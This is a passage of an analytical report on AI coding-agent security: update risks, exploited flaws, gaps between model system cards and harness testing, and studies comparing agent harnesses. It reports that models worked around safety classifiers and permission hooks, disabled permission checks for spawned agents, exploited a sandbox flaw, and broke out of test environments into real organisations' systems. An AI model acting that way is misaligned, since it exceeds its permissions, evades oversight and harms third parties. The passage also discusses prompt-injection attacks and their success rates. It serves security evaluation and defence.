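Some developers deliberately stay on an old version because they want reproducible builds, where the same inputs give the same result each time. If the agent changes between two runs, an engineer cannot easily tell whether a new failure came from the team's code or the agent.

Updates also break things. mise lists 144 releases of Claude Code in 140 days, too many for most teams to test one by one. Anthropic's stable channel skips releases with major regressions, which suggests such releases are a recurring problem. Gemini CLI's new trust model disrupted some workflows.

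The most serious worry is that the update itself may be malicious, as the unauthorised Cline release was. Xygeni, a software security company, describes a larger attack that began on November 24, 2025, in which attackers used stolen credentials to republish packages in hundreds of malicious versions. Developers who immediately installed the newest version of an affected package were at greater risk than those who waited.

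But this only justifies waiting days, not months. Cline's bad release was available for about eight hours, so even a one-day delay would have avoided it. Waiting a week would also give other users time to find many broken releases. In the five Claude Code cases with known dates, the shortest gap between fix and advisory was 14 days, so a machine that stayed a week behind would probably have had each fix before the flaw became public. During that week, the machine would still have been vulnerable to an attacker who found the flaw by comparing the two versions.

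Waiting longer adds risk but little further protection. At the average rate of advisories in early 2026, an OpenClaw operator who stayed on one version for 30 days would have missed the fixes for nearly 190 advisories, although many of them would not have applied to a given installation.

Checking signatures can reduce the need to wait. Since version 2.1.89, Anthropic has signed a list of checksums for each release, and anyone can use it to confirm that a downloaded copy matches what Anthropic built. Someone who stole only a publishing password could not produce that signature. The check would not help if attackers inserted code before Anthropic signed the release.

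Users of MCP servers may be unable to delay an update. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that the registry does not version tool definitions, the descriptions of what each server's tools do. A server can therefore change these definitions while its listing stays the same, and users have no earlier version to keep.

### Are attackers using these flaws?

The harm from a late update depends on whether anyone attacks the flaw in the meantime. In August 2026, the security company Expel counted eleven entries related to AI products in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Six were for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and two were for LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models. None was for a coding agent. RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVE records for Claude Code. None of them is in the catalogue,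 and three have a public exploit.

One of the eleven entries, on the vulnerability scanner Trivy, supports both sides of the argument about delay. The flaw was malicious code inside the product, while most of the other entries concern ordinary weaknesses that an update would have removed.

Expel also reports that only 4.2% of AI-related CVEs have "exploit evidence", a broad term that includes demonstration code and EPSS forecasts. CVE-2025-59536, for example, had an EPSS score of about 30%, which is high but does not mean that anyone had exploited it.

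The percentage is doubtful. It matches 33 CVEs out of roughly 770 for ten products, rather than out of the 1,250 that Expel tracks in total. Nine of the ten products have exactly three CVEs with exploit evidence, and the analysts profiled three CVEs for each of them, so the count may reflect how many examples they chose to present.

The same review checked whether three major scanners could detect the selected flaws. Coverage was 60% overall and 44% each for Claude and OpenClaw. Each 44% figure represents four detections out of a possible nine (three flaws across three scanners), so one new detection rule would raise it to 56%. The review may also have missed some rules, because it counted only one family of Tenable's checks and Qualys keeps most of its identifiers behind a login. Even so, a clean result from one scanner does not rule out an unpatched agent. Coverage was 94% for the eleven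 flaws in CISA's catalogue, so scanner makers seem to respond once exploitation becomes public.

A product's absence from the catalogue is stronger evidence that it hasn't been exploited when attacks on it are easier to detect. Langflow often runs on servers exposed to the internet, where defenders watch for attacks. A coding agent runs on a developer's machine with the developer's permissions, so if an attacker gets it to run a command, the record may look like ordinary work. The victim may never connect a stolen password with the agent.

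Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers had exploited five flaws in coding agents. The chance of seeing no entries in the catalogue would be about 33% if each flaw had a 20% chance of being listed (0.8^5), but about 0.03% if each had an 80% chance (0.2^5). Widespread, noisy attacks would probably be closer to the 80% case, so the lack of entries is fairly good evidence against them. It is much weaker evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen developers.

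SecurityScorecard found that 549 exposed OpenClaw copies correlated with earlier breach activity, but this does not show that attackers came in through OpenClaw. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses, so some of that activity may belong to a previous customer. Even where it belongs to the current customer, the attacker may have come in another way.

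## Do safety evaluations of models miss harness flaws?

When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card or model card describing how it tested the model for safety. These tests mostly measure how the model behaves, so they can't detect many of the flaws in the harness, the software around the model. Good results can still mean less risk from some harness flaws, and the companies also test their harnesses in ways the cards don't describe.

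### What the cards measure about agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its section on agents reports tests of whether the model helps people misuse coding and computer-use agents, how well it can run a covert influence campaign, and whether it resists prompt injection. The user is the attacker in all of these tests except the prompt injection ones, where the user is the victim, as with most harness flaws.

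No heading in the card's table of contents concerns Claude Code's permission system, sandbox or updates. The word "harnesses" appears in one heading, in the capabilities section.

Anthropic found harness failures while monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (checks that run before an action), and in very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic reports these events as evidence about the model's conduct, but a security team would also want to know why the hooks were broken and whether customers had the same fault.

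Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic tested the model in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model resists hostile text in web pages and tool results better than before, but resists it less well when users paste the text in themselves.

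Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to the section numbers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), their card covers prompt injection under agentic safety and sandbox escapes under alignment, the part about the model's own behaviour. That suggests Anthropic treats an escape mainly as evidence about the model, although the sandbox also needs repair.

OpenAI's recent reporting has a similar emphasis. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles harmful requests in agentic settings, such as planning a violent attack or committing fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its older cards for Codex models pay more attention to the harness. The GPT-5.3-Codex card lists the sandbox among its "Product-Specific Risk Mitigations", and the GPT-5.2-Codex card explains the sandbox's default limits. These passages describe how the sandbox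 is meant to work but do not show that it works that way. In CVE-2025-59532, for example, Codex's documented limit on writing files did not hold.

Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat compared the cards for an earlier generation of models and found that Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" but reported only improvements over older models, not absolute attack success rates for each surface (each kind of product, such as a browser or a coding tool). OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not break them down by surface or number of attempts. A company choosing between agents could not have used these cards to compare how well the models resist injection, let alone how well the harnesses work.

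The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two results don't conflict, because the attacks and conditions differed. If the 129 scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers can also keep looking for scenarios that the test didn't include.

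### A flaw that acts before the model

A prompt-injection test would miss CVE-2025-59536 because the test begins when the model receives hostile text. The flaw allowed a project's code to run before the user had answered the trust dialog, so the harm could be done before the model had received anything. A model would get the same score whether or not the flaw had been fixed.

Running the test inside Claude Code would not necessarily reveal a harness flaw. An automated test has nobody to answer a dialog, so it probably uses the non-interactive mode, which never shows one. The evaluators also supply the test projects and have no reason to include hostile settings unless they are testing the harness.

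The risk from harness flaws therefore has two parts, one that bypasses the model and one that runs through it. For each hostile project a developer opens, the chance of harm is:

d + (1 − d) · q · f

Here d is the chance that a harness flaw does harm without the model, q is the chance that the model makes a harmful request, and f is the chance that the harness wrongly lets that request through. The formula leaves out harm from actions that a correctly working harness permits.

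Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers open 10,000 hostile projects, and that d is 0.2%, q is 5% and f is 10%.

| Situation | Harm without the model | Harm through the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Model ten times as resistant (q = 0.5%) | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Model 100 times as resistant (q = 0.05%) | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Harness blocks better (f = 1%), original model | 20 | 5 | 25 |
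| Early-acting flaw fixed (d = 0), original model | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A tenfold improvement in the model cuts the total by 64%, and all of that reduction comes from the second column of harm. The next tenfold improvement prevents fewer than five more cases. If d were 2% instead of 0.2%, the first tenfold improvement would cut the total by only 18%.

Nobody has published values of d, q and f for a real coding agent. An injection benchmark estimates q, but only for the attacks it contains. Advisories show that d and f were above zero in particular versions, but not how large they were.

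Multiplying results from two separate tests could also understate the risk. A parsing flaw that makes a dangerous command look harmless to the harness may make it look harmless to the model too. The requests that get past the model would then be the ones the harness is most likely to miss. If f were 40% for those requests instead of 10%, the second path would cause about 200 cases of harm in the example, four times as many. Only a test of the model and harness together would detect this.

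### The model as a backstop

One argument for model evaluations is that a resistant model sometimes stops an attack that a faulty harness check would have allowed. In the April 2026 deny-rule case, Adversa saw the model refuse some obviously malicious commands after the user's rules had stopped applying. Such refusals can also protect people who haven't updated their harness, because old copies get the improved model too.

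This is a good reason to keep measuring q, but refusals are a weak substitute for a working rule. The commands that Adversa saw refused were obvious, and attackers have reason to disguise theirs. Gray Swan's figures show a less than threefold reduction from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which is useful but well short of the tenfold improvement in the example.

Greater capability may also make f worse. Rashidi describes a benchmark of containers with deliberately planted weaknesses of known kinds, which capable models can find and exploit. A new model might be ten times less likely to make a harmful request but twice as likely to find a way through when it does. In the example, that would leave ten cases on the second path instead of five.

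### Evaluations inside a real product

Some evaluations already run inside a product's harness. In 2025, OpenAI built a set of prompt injections for the Codex environment, including some meant to make the model abandon its coding task or give a particular final answer. GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of the injections, the same share as the earlier codex-1.

Harnesses are not designed to block wrong final answers. OpenAI could run tests that check only a model's final answer in Codex thousands of times without learning whether the sandbox or the approval prompt worked. A test of those safeguards has to include requests that the harness should block. It does not need a language model, because a short script can make the same requests and get the same response every time.

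Anthropic seems to have come closer to testing the model and harness together. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, as putting the success rate of injection attacks at about zero when Opus 5 runs with detectors for injected text and Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode is part of the permission system, so the result covers part of the harness as well as the model. However, it covers only attacks that go through the model, and it depends more on a second model's judgment than on the code that parses commands and resolves paths.

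For Opus 4.8, Anthropic took the opposite approach and ran a live bug bounty without harness-level defences. It described the resulting robustness as a lower bound. That is reasonable for injection, since extra safeguards should only make injection harder. But the result isn't a lower bound on the safety of the whole product, because the harness can add flaws that injection tests don't cover.

### Security work outside the cards

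Makers do a lot of harness testing that never appears in a system card. They use bug bounties, hacking contests and engineers' regression tests to look for the flaws that model evaluations miss. Google says it uses specialised teams to simulate attacks on Workspace, its office software, and collects new attacks through internal and external programmes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, describes continuously testing a tool-using model with adaptive attacks.

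Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on sandboxing during training and evaluations and in the company's internal deployments. These sections concern Anthropic's own use of its models, so they are of limited help to a customer who wants to know whether the sandbox on a laptop is secure.

Keeping harness tests out of the cards makes practical sense because a result for one version of a harness could be out of date the next day. Anthropic writes one card per model, but it can release several versions of Claude Code in a week, and other companies run the same model in their own harnesses. A separate document, updated with each release, would suit harnesses better. For now, the public mostly learns about harness tests when a test reveals a flaw and the maker publishes an advisory.

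The lack of published results extends beyond harnesses. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, uses public information and correspondence with makers to document 30 agents. The makers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. Those four included Codex and Claude Code, which also have some of the best-documented flaws. Makers may have run other tests that they never published, which the index would not count.

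### What researchers have tested

Academic work has the same gap, although it is starting to close. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on execution security into 17 categories, and 17 of the papers date from 2026. Only one paper falls under "harness-level capability evaluation". It tested the same model with five harnesses on 33 hacking puzzles and found that no harness was best at everything. Because it measured how much each harness helps a model solve puzzles, it does not show which harness has the fewest flaws.

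Other categories come closer. Six papers measure whether agents escape their limits or take dangerous actions. Two examine how well existing restrictions work, and one of these tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. It classified 69.0% to 98.6% of them as fragile, depending on the type of weakness. Rashidi found that none of the papers proposing new isolation or access-control systems had tested their designs against those weaknesses. The evidence for most of the proposals therefore comes from attacks that their own designers chose.

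Another paper in the review shows how much a result can depend on the setup around the model. It reports about 7,500 trials, across four agent products and six models, that measured how often agents took harmless but unrequested actions. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. Developers may not learn much about their own setup from a score for "the model" that leaves out the product and the instructions.

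Rashidi's counts are rough because the search was not exhaustive, Rashidi assigned each paper to one category even when it fitted several, and eight categories contain only one paper each. Rashidi confirmed what the papers reported but did not repeat their experiments.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of harnesses in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, testing OpenClaw and three similar agents. They ran each agent in its own virtual machine and restored the machine to the same state before every test. They monitored the operating system to see whether the forbidden action had happened, so they did not have to rely on the agent's own account. The attacker was either another person allowed to message the agent or the developer of an add-on the user had installed.

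| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad, general-purpose agent | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a priority | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small, simple codebase | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |

All four agents let one user obtain another user's data. Sandboxing made a clear difference in the five of 16 tests that concerned it. Only two of the 15 attempts against the three agents that used a sandbox worked, while all five worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default.

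Pirch and colleagues also repeated the tests on IronClaw with two other models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the attacks still worked, though some had to be reworded, and one failed with GPT-5.5. These results support their view that the weaknesses lay mainly in the agents' design, but they are weaker evidence about newer models, which may refuse more often.

The table counts attacks that worked in at least one of three trials, so its numbers are not failure rates. An attack that works 20% of the time would have about a 49% chance of being counted (1 − 0.8^3). Several successes may also share one cause, such as the lack of separation between users. IronClaw and Nanobot tie at seven successful attacks each, but more of the tests applied to Nanobot, so it blocked a larger share of the attacks it faced.

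The study also excludes coding agents, on the grounds that their makers control the environment, tools and privileges more tightly. Its figures therefore can't be applied to Claude Code or Codex, but its method could be, since it needs only a clean machine, a list of forbidden outcomes and a monitor outside the agent.

### When the environment and the model both fail

Evaluations also run on software that can fail. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from or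 through a third party's test environment and got into an organisation's real systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September 9.

Anthropic examined the four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

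Either a closed network or better judgment by the models could have prevented the harm. If the network had been closed, the models' poor judgment would have affected only a simulation. Models with better judgment would have stopped when they saw signs of a real company's systems. Inspecting the environment could have found the open connection without showing that a model would misuse it, and a test in a closed environment could have shown the models' recklessness but not that the next environment was open.

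These cases differ from ordinary coding work because Anthropic had asked the models to attack computers, no outsider was steering them, and the faulty boundary belonged to a test environment instead of Claude Code. The cases still show why attributing an incident entirely to the model or entirely to the software can be misleading.

In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of what the incidents revealed. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that Anthropic's alignment tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents. These scenarios should give a better estimate of how a model behaves when a boundary is open, but finding the open boundary is a separate task.

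Researchers have also begun to test the software that runs AI safety evaluations. One paper in Rashidi's review checked an open-source evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework ran code written by a model.

### What outside assessors may examine

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

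OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's access at Anthropic looks broad enough for its staff to ask how the company tests Claude Code's permission checks, or how long reported flaws stay open. At OpenAI, whether assessors can ask such questions depends on each agreed scope. Harness security would be an unusual subject for any of the four organisations, which mostly study what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally. For example, Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. An assessor who found an unpatched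 harness flaw would have good reason to report it privately first, and OpenAI's right to ask for a delay would then work much like an ordinary disclosure embargo.
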